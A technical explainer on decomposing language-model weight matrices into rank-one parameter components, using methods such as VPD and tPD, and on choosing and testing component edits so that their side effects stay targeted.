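# Editing a language model through its parameter components, and checking that the edit is targeted

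## What a parameter component is and what it means to edit one

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). What the network learned in training is stored in its parameters, millions or billions of numbers arranged in grids called weight matrices. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods, dating from 2025, for splitting those matrices into many small parts, called parameter components, that a person can study one at a time. Researchers hope that each component does a single recognisable job, such as fetching information from the previous token. If so, someone could change one behaviour of the model by editing the matching component and leave everything else as it was, though they would need to measure whether anything else had changed.

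### From text to prediction

A language model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A weight matrix W takes in a vector x and produces another, y = Wx. These vectors, called activations, vary with the input text, while the weights stay fixed after training. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to it. A layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions using four matrices (query, key, value and output). It also has an MLP block, which processes each position separately using an up-projection matrix, a nonlinear function and then a down-projection matrix.

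The last matrix in the model, the unembedding, holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit, or raw score, is the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Pushing the residual stream towards a token's unembedding vector therefore makes that token more likely.

Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts real text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. A token given a probability of 0.25 contributes 1.39 to the average. KL divergence measures how much two models' predictions differ. If the original model puts 0.7 on one token and 0.3 on another, and the edited model puts 0.5 on each, the KL divergence from original to edited is about 0.08. Identical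 predictions give 0, and there is no upper limit. KL divergence is usually more informative for judging an edit, because an edit can change many predictions while barely changing the average cross-entropy.

Two older techniques are useful for comparison. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes less compute than full retraining. It freezes W and trains an add-on matrix, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one, on examples of the desired behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. These directions, called features, often match a concept that a person can name. Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a short account of one decomposition method by the interpretability company that developed it, criticises SAEs for decoding the inputs and outputs of a computation without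 describing the model itself. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) similarly argues that finding a feature does not reveal which weights create or use it, which someone editing the weights needs to know.

### One matrix as a sum of simple ones

The simplest matrix that does anything at all is a rank-one matrix, the outer product UVᵀ of two vectors. Its entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in U times the j-th number in V. Parameter decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of such pieces, called subcomponents, and a remainder:

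W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ + Δ

Given an activation x, a single subcomponent contributes U(V·x) to the output. The dot product V·x is one number, large when x points along V and zero when x is at right angles to it. So the subcomponent adds U to the output, scaled by how much of V is in x. V is the read direction and U is the write direction. Subcomponents are attractive to edit because this is all they do.

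Flipping the signs of both U and V leaves UVᵀ unchanged, so a subcomponent may well have its main effect on inputs where V·x is negative. Anyone who replaces U has to check the sign of V·x on the inputs where the subcomponent matters.

The Delta component, Δ, is what remains of W after subtracting all the subcomponents. Including it makes the decomposition parameter-faithful by definition, meaning that the parts sum exactly to the weights of the target model (the trained model under study). Δ can have any rank, so it could in principle hide a good deal of computation. The training described below is meant to keep it small and inactive.

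The singular value decomposition can reproduce any matrix with 768 rows using at most 768 rank-one pieces. Parameter decomposition methods allow more pieces because a network can represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, which is called superposition. The network gives the concepts slightly overlapping directions, which works because few concepts are present at once. Goodfire illustrates this with a toy network that represents five input features in a two-dimensional space. An early decomposition method, allowed twenty subcomponents, recovered the five directions with one subcomponent each and shrank the other fifteen to almost nothing. Two pieces would have been enough to reproduce the matrix, but each would have mixed several features, so deleting one would have damaged all the features in it.

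A subcomponent lives in one matrix, but a function of the model may need several matrices. A parameter component is therefore, strictly speaking, a group of subcomponents that jointly carry out one function. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a clustering procedure that merges subcomponents the model tends to need on the same tokens, but rarely uses it because single subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own.

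### How VPD chooses the pieces

Infinitely many sets of rank-one matrices add up to the same W. Bushnaq and colleagues' method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), chooses among them by aiming for four properties. The parts should be parameter-faithful. They should be minimal, meaning that the model needs as few of them as possible on any one input. Each should be simple. They should also be mechanistically faithful, meaning that on any input, every subset that includes the needed parts should reproduce the model's output. VPD trains the parts on successive batches of text while the target model's weights stay frozen.

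A second network, the causal importance network, first predicts which subcomponents matter. It takes the target model's activations and produces a number g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token. A value of 0 means the prediction is that the subcomponent can be removed at that token, wholly or partly, without changing the output, and a value of 1 means the prediction is that it can't. Goodfire's summary gives the example of the knowledge that Paris is the capital of France, which should be removable on any prompt that doesn't require it. Based on its published dimensions, the causal importance network has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model that VPD decomposed with it.

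Next the method puts the guess at risk. It multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m, which it may set anywhere between g and 1:

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r between 0 and 1

A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays fully on. One with g = 0.3 can drop to as little as 30 per cent of its strength, and one with g = 0 can be removed completely. The Delta component counts as unimportant everywhere, so its mask can take any value. Multiplying a component by a number below 1 is called ablation, whether it weakens the component or removes it completely.

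VPD picks the values of r in two ways. Random ablation draws them uniformly. Adversarial ablation uses gradient ascent to search for the values that push the masked model's predictions as far as possible from the original model's. Random draws test the average case, which can look fine even when a particular combination of values ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained without the adversary have such combinations. Their published decomposition withstands a short adversarial search but fails under a long one.

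The search also needs limits, because an unrestricted adversary would reject decompositions that most people would accept. In a network with superposition, every unused part adds a little noise to the output, and this noise mostly cancels. An adversary tuned to a single text could remove the parts whose noise is negative and keep those whose noise is positive, so that the remaining noise adds up to a large total. For evaluation, VPD therefore makes the optimiser use one set of r values for all the texts in a batch, which favours faults that recur across texts over flukes in one of them. In training, where speed matters more, the r values persist from batch to batch and the optimiser improves them a little at each step.

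Finally, the method measures the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original model's, and adjusts the U vectors, V vectors and causal importance network together.

The test has to cover every combination of ablations because weaker tests are easy to cheat. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an artificial decomposition with one component per training text, each built to reproduce the model's output on that text alone, and one extra component to make the total come out right. If the test only switches off all the unimportant components together, this lookup table passes perfectly, even though it can be built without looking at the model's weights. It fails once the test leaves some of the unimportant components on, because they add unrelated contributions to the output. A subtler case is a pair of components that push the output in opposite directions by equal amounts.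 Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes a lot, so VPD counts both as important. This is useful for editing, because an editor may well remove just one.

The complete training objective is a weighted sum of five terms.

| Loss term | What it penalises | Property it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence from the original model under the worst masks found | Mechanistic faithfulness |
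| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence from the original model under random masks | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Importance minimality | The sum of gᵖ over subcomponents and tokens | Minimality |
| Frequency minimality | An extra charge for subcomponents that matter on many tokens | Simplicity |
| Delta-L2 | The squared entries of the Delta component | Parameter-faithfulness |

With the reconstruction terms alone, the causal importance network could set g = 1 everywhere, which would prevent any ablation of the subcomponents, so training would not reveal which of them matter. The importance term penalizes high values of g. Its exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of the subcomponents in use. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the weight on this term is one of the most sensitive settings in the method, because reconstruction collapses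 if it is too high and too many subcomponents are active at once if it is too low.

The frequency term discourages two unrelated jobs from sharing a single rank-one subcomponent. Some decompositions showed signs of this, with a subcomponent that seemed to do one thing when V·x was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The importance term gives no reason to separate the two jobs. If a combined subcomponent has g = 1 on eight tokens in a batch, its penalty is 8, the same as the total for two separate subcomponents with g = 1 on four tokens each. The frequency term multiplies each subcomponent's total by log₂(1 + total), which gives 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4 for the combined subcomponent and 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6 for the separate ones, so splitting lowers the penalty. According to the paper, this penalty worked well enough, but it and the other losses may not be the best choices.

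### Where the method came from

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), from early 2025, was the first of these methods. Each of its components was as large as the entire network, and it used gradients to estimate which ones mattered. Apollo Research reported that, after a lot of tuning, APD largely succeeded in splitting toy networks into their known mechanisms, though some mechanisms were still mixed. In June 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the rank-one subcomponents, the learned causal importances and the random masks. In November 2025, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* covered a two-layer attention-only transformer, and GPT-2 small on just two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. VPD added the adversary and the frequency term in April 2026, and was the first to decompose a whole language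 model. There are two newer variants. Targeted Parameter Decomposition (tPD), from *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026), decomposes only what a chosen set of inputs uses. Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), from Cao and colleagues, ties each component to an activation feature.

### The 67-million-parameter model

Several of the editing experiments use the same target model, which Bushnaq and colleagues trained for VPD. It is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding matrices. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions, and its context window is 512 tokens. They trained it on an uncopyrighted subset of The Pile, a large public collection of prose and code. The model is tiny by current standards. It can finish common phrases and close brackets, but it isn't useful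 for answering questions.

VPD decomposed the six matrices in each of the model's four layers, 24 in total, but not the embedding or unembedding. It started with 38,912 subcomponents, including 3,584 for each MLP down-projection (768 rows by 3,072 columns) and 512 for each query and key matrix. By the end of training, just under 10,000 were still alive, meaning that their average causal importance exceeded one millionth.

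| Layer | Subcomponents at the start | Alive at the end | In use per token, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| All | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

About 205 subcomponents, or 2.1 per cent of the living ones, have a causal importance above zero at a typical token. The number of living subcomponents doesn't seem to depend on how many the method starts with. When Bushnaq and colleagues reran VPD with half, double and four times the starting number, the living count (by a slightly different definition) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This is reassuring for editing, because if the method had used the extra subcomponents to split one mechanism into several near-copies, deleting one copy would have left the others active.

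Reconstruction quality is more mixed. The original model has a cross-entropy of 2.71 on held-out text. With every subcomponent fully on and only the Delta component missing, the figure is 2.72. With random masks it is 2.84, and keeping only the subcomponents with a causal importance above zero gives 2.94. Cross-entropy falls very slowly late in training, so even these small gaps correspond to a lot of training. The original model had reached the same three losses after 82, 27 and 12 per cent of its training run. The 205 or so active subcomponents therefore account for the model's behaviour at a token roughly as well as a version of the model that had stopped training very early.

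That loss does not carry over to an edited model, because the edit changes the original W, which keeps the Delta component and all the other subcomponents at full strength. A poor decomposition does, however, give an editor a misleading picture of what the edited piece does and where.

### What an edit changes

Suppose an editor keeps a subcomponent's read direction V and changes its write direction from U to U + d, where d is any vector of the same length as U. The matrix becomes

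W′ = W + dVᵀ

and its output on an activation x becomes

W′x = Wx + d(V·x)

The edit changes the output by d(V·x). The vector d is the same for every input, and the number V·x scales it for each input. The three kinds of edit that researchers have tried differ only in d. Deleting the subcomponent gives d = −U. Rescaling it by a factor s gives d = (s − 1)U, which is deletion at s = 0 and no change at s = 1. Rewriting it by replacing U with U′ gives d = U′ − U.

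The formula is exact when only one matrix is edited, because x comes from earlier parts of the model that the edit doesn't change. When several layers are edited, the earlier edits change the x that later layers receive. A rank-one LoRA add-on also has the form dVᵀ, but LoRA training fits both vectors to its examples. In a component edit, V comes from the decomposition and the editor chooses only d.

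A small example shows where side effects come from. Suppose a subcomponent has V = (0.6, 0.8) and U = (1, 2), and receives two activations of about the same length. The first, (3, 4), comes from a token where the editor wants a change. It points straight along V, so V·x = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The second, (4, −2.5), comes from a token where the edit should have no effect. It is nearly perpendicular to V, so V·x = 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4.

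| Edit | d | Change where V·x = 5 | Change where V·x = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | (−1, −2) | (−5, −10) | (−0.4, −0.8) |
| Rescale by s = 0.5 | (−0.5, −1) | (−2.5, −5) | (−0.2, −0.4) |
| Rewrite to U′ = (3, −2) | (2, −4) | (10, −20) | (0.8, −1.6) |

In every row the first change is 12.5 times the second. That ratio depends on V and the two inputs, not on d, so an editor who doubles d to strengthen the intended effect also doubles the unintended one. At the edited matrix, targeting therefore depends on picking a subcomponent whose V·x is large where the behaviour occurs and close to zero everywhere else.

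Suppose one token in a thousand resembles the first input and the other 999 resemble the second. Deletion then removes 5 units of U on the one token and 0.4 units on each of the others, or about 400 units across the 999. Most of the disturbance falls on text unrelated to the edit, but the change on each of those tokens is too small to notice. An average over ordinary text can therefore give quite a different impression of the edit from a close look at the most affected tokens.

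How much a change in a matrix's output alters the model's predictions depends partly on the matrix. Attention output and MLP down-projection matrices write into the residual stream, so if w is a token's unembedding vector, the direct effect on that token's logit is (w·d)(V·x), ignoring later layers and the final normalisation. Raising a logit by 0.4 multiplies the token's odds by about 1.5. This raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, or 0.001 to 0.0015, but only the first change would make much difference to what the model writes. Changing a query or key matrix affects predictions less directly, by altering which earlier tokens the model attends to.

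A causal importance of zero doesn't imply that V·x is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the two quantities apart because a subcomponent can respond strongly to an activation and still not affect the output, if something later in the model suppresses its effect. With superposition, some response on irrelevant tokens is normal. This need not matter for deletion. VPD's masks run from g to 1, so training has already removed the subcomponent, wholly and partly, on tokens where its importance is zero, and has reduced the resulting damage. But an editor's deletion applies at every token, including any where the model needs the same subcomponent for some other purpose.

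There is no such protection for rewriting a component or scaling it above its original strength, because both take the weights outside the range that the masks covered. On the second input above, the later layers may be unaffected by losing 0.4 of U and still react to gaining 0.4 of U′, a direction that this subcomponent never wrote before. Vigouroux and Sharkey call swapping write directions a stricter test of a decomposition than ablation, because training does not explicitly optimise for such swaps.

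## Finding the components to edit

An editor can search a decomposition of the whole model for a subcomponent with a suitable read direction, or decompose only the parts of the model that a chosen set of inputs uses.

### The whole model or only a part

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, but one run can be reused for any number of edits. The VPD run on the 67-million-parameter model processed about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model was trained on. Each token also passed through the much larger causal importance network and masked copies of the model. Trial runs add to this compute. Bushnaq and colleagues list six settings that usually need adjusting for a new model, including separate learning rates for the decomposition and the adversary. Cao and colleagues have since trained a single causal importance network for the whole of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers,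 and give a budget of 2 billion tokens for their parameter decompositions.

A targeted run with tPD takes much less computation than a full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that decomposing the 67-million-parameter model on CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, took about 7 per cent of the computation of the full run. It ran for an eighth as many steps and started with 6,584 subcomponents instead of 38,912. About fourteen such runs would take as much computation as one full decomposition, so someone planning many unrelated edits to one model may do better with the full one. In a toy network with 100 known mechanisms, full decomposition needed at least 100 subcomponents per matrix and about 2,500 training steps, while tPD, aimed at three of the mechanisms, worked with as few as five subcomponents and converged in about 500 steps.

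The editor has to know in advance which inputs matter, though, and has to be careful about what else goes into the training data.

### Why target data alone is not enough

Running an ordinary decomposition on only the target inputs is simplest, but it can produce parts that are useless for editing, even if they perfectly reproduce the model's output on those inputs.

Vigouroux and Sharkey show why with TMS 5-2-id, which squeezes five input features into two dimensions like the toy network described earlier. It then passes them through an identity matrix (which leaves every vector unchanged) and expands them back to five. Decomposing it on all five features again gives one subcomponent per feature in the first and last matrices, plus two permanently active ones for the identity matrix. Now suppose the target data contains only feature 2. Every input has the form (0, x₂, 0, 0, 0), so for any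 read direction V in the first matrix,

V·x = V₂x₂

The other four entries of V have no effect on the training data, so they can take any values. Suppose V comes out as (0.9, 1, −0.7, 0.4, −1.2). Deleting this subcomponent removes one unit of U when feature 2 is present at strength 1, as intended. But it also adds 1.2 units of U when feature 5 is present at strength 1, which is a larger change, on an input the edit wasn't meant to affect. With the correct read direction, (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), the deletion would have no effect when only feature 5 is present.

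Requiring the subcomponents to add up to the original matrix doesn't help, because unused subcomponents can make up the difference. The target-only run produced many such subcomponents, which were never active on feature 2 but had non-zero weights for the other four features.

Read directions can be far more arbitrary in language models. The Python lines "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" are each three tokens long. Their first token is the same, so a matrix that reads the residual stream receives only five different activation vectors. In a 768-dimensional stream, this leaves the read directions arbitrary in at least 763 dimensions. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a 12-layer model on these two lines alone, deleting any of the resulting subcomponents had heavy side effects on other text.

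An earlier attempt to decompose a model on isolated prompts went better than this argument suggests. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs Smith decomposed GPT-2 small on the sentences "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", using random masks but no adversary. They found 96 active subcomponents. In the first layer's MLP, two were active only on pieces of Kobe Bryant's name ("obe" and "Bryant") and one only on "Woods".

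They did not subtract these subcomponents directly. They measured how strongly the original matrix carries the read direction to the write direction, and removed that amount:

W′ = W − (ûᵀWv̂)ûv̂ᵀ

Here û and v̂ are the write and read directions scaled to length 1. The edit substantially reduced the probability of the correct sport and left unrelated examples largely unaffected, including a set of 100 factual sentences generated with GPT-5. For Bryant, the largest drop required suppressing a direction on both names. The edit affected recall of the sport from the athlete but not the reverse, since the model still named Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

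Christensen and Riggs Smith also recognized that a decomposition with so little text to reproduce can create a small mechanism that the original model doesn't have, such as a few subcomponents in the last layer that write the answer straight into the residual stream. They therefore added losses that swap in the decomposed matrices for only a random subset of layers at a time and keep the original matrices elsewhere, so that a newly created mechanism can't depend on other newly created parts.

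Vigouroux and Sharkey describe this work as unmodified parameter decomposition, which overlooks the added losses. Their criticism still holds, because the added losses use the same two sentences and so don't constrain directions that those sentences don't activate. The good results on the 100 control sentences are fairly weak evidence against the criticism. Those sentences are short statements of well-known facts, such as "The sun is a star", and Christensen and Riggs Smith call their own evaluation qualitative and task-specific. Vigouroux and Sharkey checked more than 100,000 tokens of general text and scored each deletion by its 99th-percentile KL divergence, which is much more likely to expose damage. The suppression formula may also have contributed to the good results, since it takes the size of the edit from the original matrix rather than the subcomponent.

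### How tPD uses a second stream of text

tPD fixes the problem by training on general text as well as target text, without trying to explain the general text. Each training step takes one batch of each, usually of equal size, and adds up the gradients from both before updating the subcomponents and the causal importance network. The two batches get different masks.

| | Target text | Non-target text |
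|---|---|---|
| Mask on the Delta component | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Always 1 |
| Masks on the subcomponents | From g to 1, adversarial and random | From g to 1, random only |
| Weight of the importance penalty | Single | Double |

On target text, the adversary can remove the Delta component completely, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's output alone. On non-target text, the Delta component stays fully on and can perform most of the model's computation. It has no importance penalty, so the loss is lowest when it holds every mechanism that the model never uses on target text. Training keeps the Delta component small in VPD, but in tPD it is a full-rank matrix that holds most of the model.

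The non-target stream also determines the entries of V that were previously arbitrary. A subcomponent that responds to general text will disturb the output when the random masks weaken it. Training can prevent this by raising the subcomponent's causal importance on that text, which incurs twice the usual penalty, or by changing V so that the subcomponent responds less to it. These training conditions closely resemble a deletion edit, which removes one subcomponent from an otherwise complete model.

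When feature 2 is the target in the toy network, tPD finds one subcomponent in each matrix. The subcomponents in the first and last matrices are similar to those from the full decomposition. The one in the identity matrix covers only feature 2's direction, because the target data lies along no other. When features 1, 2 and 3 are the target, tPD recovers the whole identity matrix.

Narrow target data can also lead tPD to merge separate jobs into one subcomponent. Suppose two subcomponents of one matrix are always active together on the target text, with V₁·x = 2 and V₂·x = 3 every time. Together they write 2U₁ + 3U₂. A single subcomponent with that sum as its write direction does the same thing with half the importance penalty, but an editor can no longer change one job without changing the other. On the two import lines, tPD found 77 subcomponents in the 67-million-parameter model, while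 the same inputs activate 1,708 in the full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey attribute this difference to merging, but the two runs also used different penalties and training lengths, which may explain some of it.

Including target inputs that activate one subcomponent but not another makes it possible to separate their jobs. A decomposition of the numpy line alone can't distinguish a subcomponent for "numpy" from one for import statements in general, because both are active on every example. Adding the pandas line separates them.

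### Shortlisting candidates

Either kind of decomposition leaves an editor with dozens to thousands of subcomponents. The obvious first filter is causal importance at the tokens where the behaviour occurs. A cut-off of about 0.1 is sensible, since ignoring lower values raises the 67-million-parameter model's cross-entropy only from 2.94 to 2.95. The filtered list will still include subcomponents that are important on nearly all tokens. In that model's second layer, for example, one query and one key subcomponent that direct attention to recent tokens are important on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens respectively.

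Causal importance can also make a subcomponent look more selective than an edit to it would be. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a query subcomponent that responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but is usually important only after words like "it" and "there", as in "there is". In "she was", it responds as usual but has no effect, because no earlier token has a matching key. Rewriting the subcomponent would change the query there too, and the new query might well match an earlier token's key.

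Comparing how often a subcomponent is important on target text and on general text filters out those that are important on all kinds of text. Vigouroux and Sharkey made their CSS shortlist this way because many of the 1,638 subcomponents from that run were also active on other kinds of text. The comparison can mislead if the general text contains some of the target text. One of their CSS subcomponents also activated in samples of HTML and Python, which turned out to contain snippets of CSS. The comparison also counts a token where deleting the subcomponent would barely matter the same as one where deleting it would ruin the prediction.

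Automatic labels are quicker to read than lists of examples. For the full decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to label each subcomponent in about eight words, giving it up to 30 passages in which the subcomponent was important and statistics on the tokens involved. They point out several mistakes in the labels. The labels for two query subcomponents omitted that they tend to activate on the tokens right after the first token of a text. Another omitted that its subcomponent matters when the decomposed model is about to predict an object pronoun. Small samples make some omissions likely. If a second role accounts for 2 per cent of a subcomponent's activity, a random sample of 30 passages has a 55 per cent chance of containing no example of it.

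Attribution estimates how much each subcomponent contributes to a particular prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the rate at which the output changes with the subcomponent's activation, the activation itself, and the subcomponent's causal importance. On "The princess lost", where the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586, the largest positive attribution came from a subcomponent of the last layer's attention output matrix. Deleting it changed the top prediction to "his", so in this case attribution correctly identified a subcomponent that mattered. But the rate of change only describes the effect of small changes, so attribution can greatly underestimate the effect of removing a subcomponent entirely when a softmax already puts nearly all its weight on one option.

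A small set of subcomponents can be enough to produce a prediction and still leave out others that affect it. Six subcomponents were enough to predict "her" with probability 0.895, higher than in the original model. But when an adversary chose how strongly to leave the others on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary gave a set of 150, most of which presumably help suppress other predictions.

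The most direct method is to delete each candidate alone and measure what changes. On the prompt "< u , v", the model gives a closing ">" a probability of 0.547. Deleting one MLP subcomponent lowers this to 0.158, deleting another lowers it to 0.243, and deleting both lowers it to 0.046. But a subcomponent can have a large effect without being specific to the task. Deleting one attention output subcomponent in the last layer also destroys the prediction, but Bushnaq and colleagues think it mainly sets the typical size of activations, so deleting it would probably damage many other predictions too. The effects of each deletion therefore have to be measured on general text as well.

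Deletion can also miss a mechanism that has a backup. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network to copy a number while randomly switching off one or the other of its attention layers, so that both layers learned the task. The decomposition left many of the copying subcomponents in the Delta component, because one working copy is enough to reproduce the output. Deleting the copy that the decomposition did find will therefore change little. To look for backups, Vigouroux and Sharkey delete a subcomponent from the full model and then from a reduced model containing only the active subcomponents. If the KL divergence rises by less than 0.1 in the full model but by more than 0.2 in the reduced one, something in the full model is probably compensating for the deletion. This check works for only a small fraction of subcomponents. In the 12-layer model, it showed no sign of backups for the import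 lines, but some for CSS.

Causal importance, frequency and deletion damage all ignore the sign of V·x, so they can't show whether a subcomponent has one effect when V·x is positive and a different one when it is negative. Suppose V·x is −5 on the target tokens and +4 in some unrelated context. A new write direction that raises a token's logit on the target will lower it in the other context, and the subcomponent's original output there will be lost. The sign may need more attention in Vigouroux and Sharkey's tPD runs, because the losses they list don't include VPD's frequency penalty, which discourages a subcomponent from combining separate roles in this way.

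### A procedure for choosing

An editor can combine these methods, starting with the cheap ones.

1. Collect inputs that show the behaviour, and close relatives that should stay the same, such as the pandas line if the numpy line is the target.
2. Use a whole-model decomposition if one exists. Otherwise run tPD with both sets as target text and a broad sample of the model's training data as non-target text.
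3. List the subcomponents whose causal importance exceeds about 0.1 where the behaviour occurs. Remove those that are also important on the close relatives, or often important on general text from which the target behaviour has been filtered out. If the list is still long, rank it by attribution.
4. Delete each remaining candidate alone from the original model, and keep those that change the target predictions a lot and general text very little. Then delete the survivors together, in case they back each other up.
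5. Read a fresh sample of passages for each survivor, including some where its causal importance is low, and compare them with its label.
6. Record V·x at every token where the subcomponent is important. If the values fall on both sides of zero and the two sides come from unrelated contexts, choose another subcomponent.
7. Before rewriting, also check that V·x is small where causal importance is zero. Then set the direction of the new U by the sign of V·x on the target tokens. If V·x is negative there, as it was for the emoticon subcomponent that Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote, U has to point away from the unembedding vector of the token that the editor wants to promote.

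## Setting the tests for a targeted edit

It is safer to settle the test inputs, the measures and the passing scores before making an edit, because there are many reasonable ways to measure side effects and they often disagree. Someone who tries ten subcomponents at five strengths and scores each edit on four measures will have 200 scores, and a few will look good by luck. Vigouroux and Sharkey did part of this when they swapped write directions. They picked two pairs of subcomponents in advance and report that they tried no others. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked their emoticon edit because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that handled only emoticons, so its result is weak evidence of how an edit to a typical behaviour would go.

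### Writing down the scope

In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) define an edit's scope as the inputs it should affect. They were correcting models' answers to factual questions. If an edit changes the answer to "Who is the UK prime minister?" to Boris Johnson, its scope includes rewordings of that question and questions whose answers follow from the edit, such as which country Johnson leads. The hardest cases lie near the boundary of the scope. For example, one of their edits changes the recorded class of the ship USS Lawrence, and the matching test checks that the model's answer for the class of USS Sumner stays the same.

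A component edit needs the same kind of list. Suppose the aim is to stop a model from completing "import numpy as" with "np".

| Inputs | Examples | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Should change | The line "import numpy as" at the top of many different Python files | "np" becomes unlikely |
| Should change with them | The same line indented inside a function, or quoted in a tutorial | "np" becomes unlikely |
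| Similar, but should not change | "import pandas as"; "np" as an abbreviation for something else | Same predictions as before |
| Everything else | Prose, other languages, other code | Same predictions as before |

Some inputs don't clearly belong in any row. One example is a file that has already imported numpy as np. The model should still predict "np" further down if the aim is only to change the import line, but arguably not if the aim is to make the model forget the abbreviation. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the correct scope may be unknown or ambiguous. The editor has to pick an answer in advance, because otherwise either outcome could count as a success.

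Labelling the test tokens by reading the text, or with a simple rule, avoids two problems that arise when the component's activity defines the edit's scope. Bushnaq and colleagues used activity when they measured the probability of "o" on the tokens where their emoticon subcomponent is active. If that subcomponent also responded to an ordinary colon somewhere, a higher probability of "o" there would count towards the edit's success. If it missed an emoticon, that emoticon would count as off-target text, where the edit is supposed to change nothing. It could well miss some, since they found six subcomponents in the same matrix that respond to the first characters of emoticons, and edited only one.

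### The basic measures

Let P be the original model's next-token probabilities and P\* the edited model's. The simplest measure of the on-target effect is the average probability of the intended token y over the set T of positions where the behaviour should change:

on-target probability = (1/|T|) Σ P\*ₜ(y), summed over the positions t in T

For a deletion, y is the token the editor wants to suppress, so a lower probability is better. The editor should also report the original model's probability, since a final probability of 0.6 means little if the model started at 0.55.

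For off-target effects, the KL divergence at a single position is

Dₜ = Σ Pₜ(w) ln(Pₜ(w) / P\*ₜ(w)), summed over every token w in the vocabulary

Bushnaq and colleagues average this over two sets of tokens, both defined in terms of firings. A firing is a token where the edited subcomponent is causally important.

- Surrounding KL is the average of Dₜ over the 20 tokens before and the 20 tokens after each firing.
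- Global KL is the average of Dₜ over all tokens, sampled from the whole dataset, where the subcomponent is not causally important.

Surrounding KL concentrates on text where damage is likely, but the two halves of the window pick up different kinds of damage. A transformer language model passes information only forwards, so the edit's effect at a firing can't reach earlier tokens. Any change before the firing comes from the subcomponent's weak response to those tokens, or from a previous firing. After the firing, attention can also carry the changed activations into later predictions. If all the damage comes after the firing, averaging the two halves makes it look half as large, so it is better to report them separately.

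Global KL covers a much wider range of text, but any mistakes in the causal importance network affect it. If the subcomponent has a second role in an unrelated context, the network should mark it as important there, and global KL then leaves out the tokens where the edit does the most harm. If the editor labels the scope by hand, they can instead average over every token outside it.

Vigouroux and Sharkey excluded sequences that contain the target prompts from their check on general text. This stops the intended change from counting as damage, but it also removes the rest of the Python files that contain those prompts, where an edit to the import line is most likely to have side effects. Excluding only the target tokens would keep that text in the test.

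The last basic measure is cross-entropy by domain. For each kind of text, such as English prose, French or Python, the editor subtracts the original model's cross-entropy from the edited model's. Overall cross-entropy would mostly reflect the kinds of text that make up most of the test set. If French is 1 per cent of the tokens and its cross-entropy rises by 1, the overall figure rises by only 0.01, although the model now gives the correct French token about 2.7 times less probability on average. An editor who tries to remove German and checks only English would miss the damage to French.

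### How an average hides rare damage

Two edits can have the same mean KL divergence even if one barely changes the model's predictions on 99.9 per cent of tokens and ruins them on the rest, while the other changes them slightly on every token.

| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| KL on 99.9% of tokens | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| KL on the other 0.1% | 5 | 0.006 |
| Mean | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 99th percentile | 0.001 | 0.006 |
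| 99.95th percentile | 5 | 0.006 |
| Share of tokens with KL above 1 | 0.1% | 0% |

The mean KL divergence for edit A is 0.999 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 5 ≈ 0.006. If the original model is certain of the next token, the edited model gives that token a probability of 0.994 at a KL divergence of 0.006, and 0.007 at a KL divergence of 5. If the damaged tokens, 0.1 per cent of the total, are spread at random, about 40 per cent of 512-token texts contain at least one.

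The 99th percentile, which Vigouroux and Sharkey use, doesn't solve the problem here because it ignores the worst 1 per cent of tokens (1,000 out of 100,000), and so makes edit A look better than edit B. A higher percentile catches this case but could miss rarer damage. The most informative report would give several percentiles, the share of tokens above a fixed threshold, and the worst few dozen tokens with their surrounding text. Reading those tokens may also show what they have in common.

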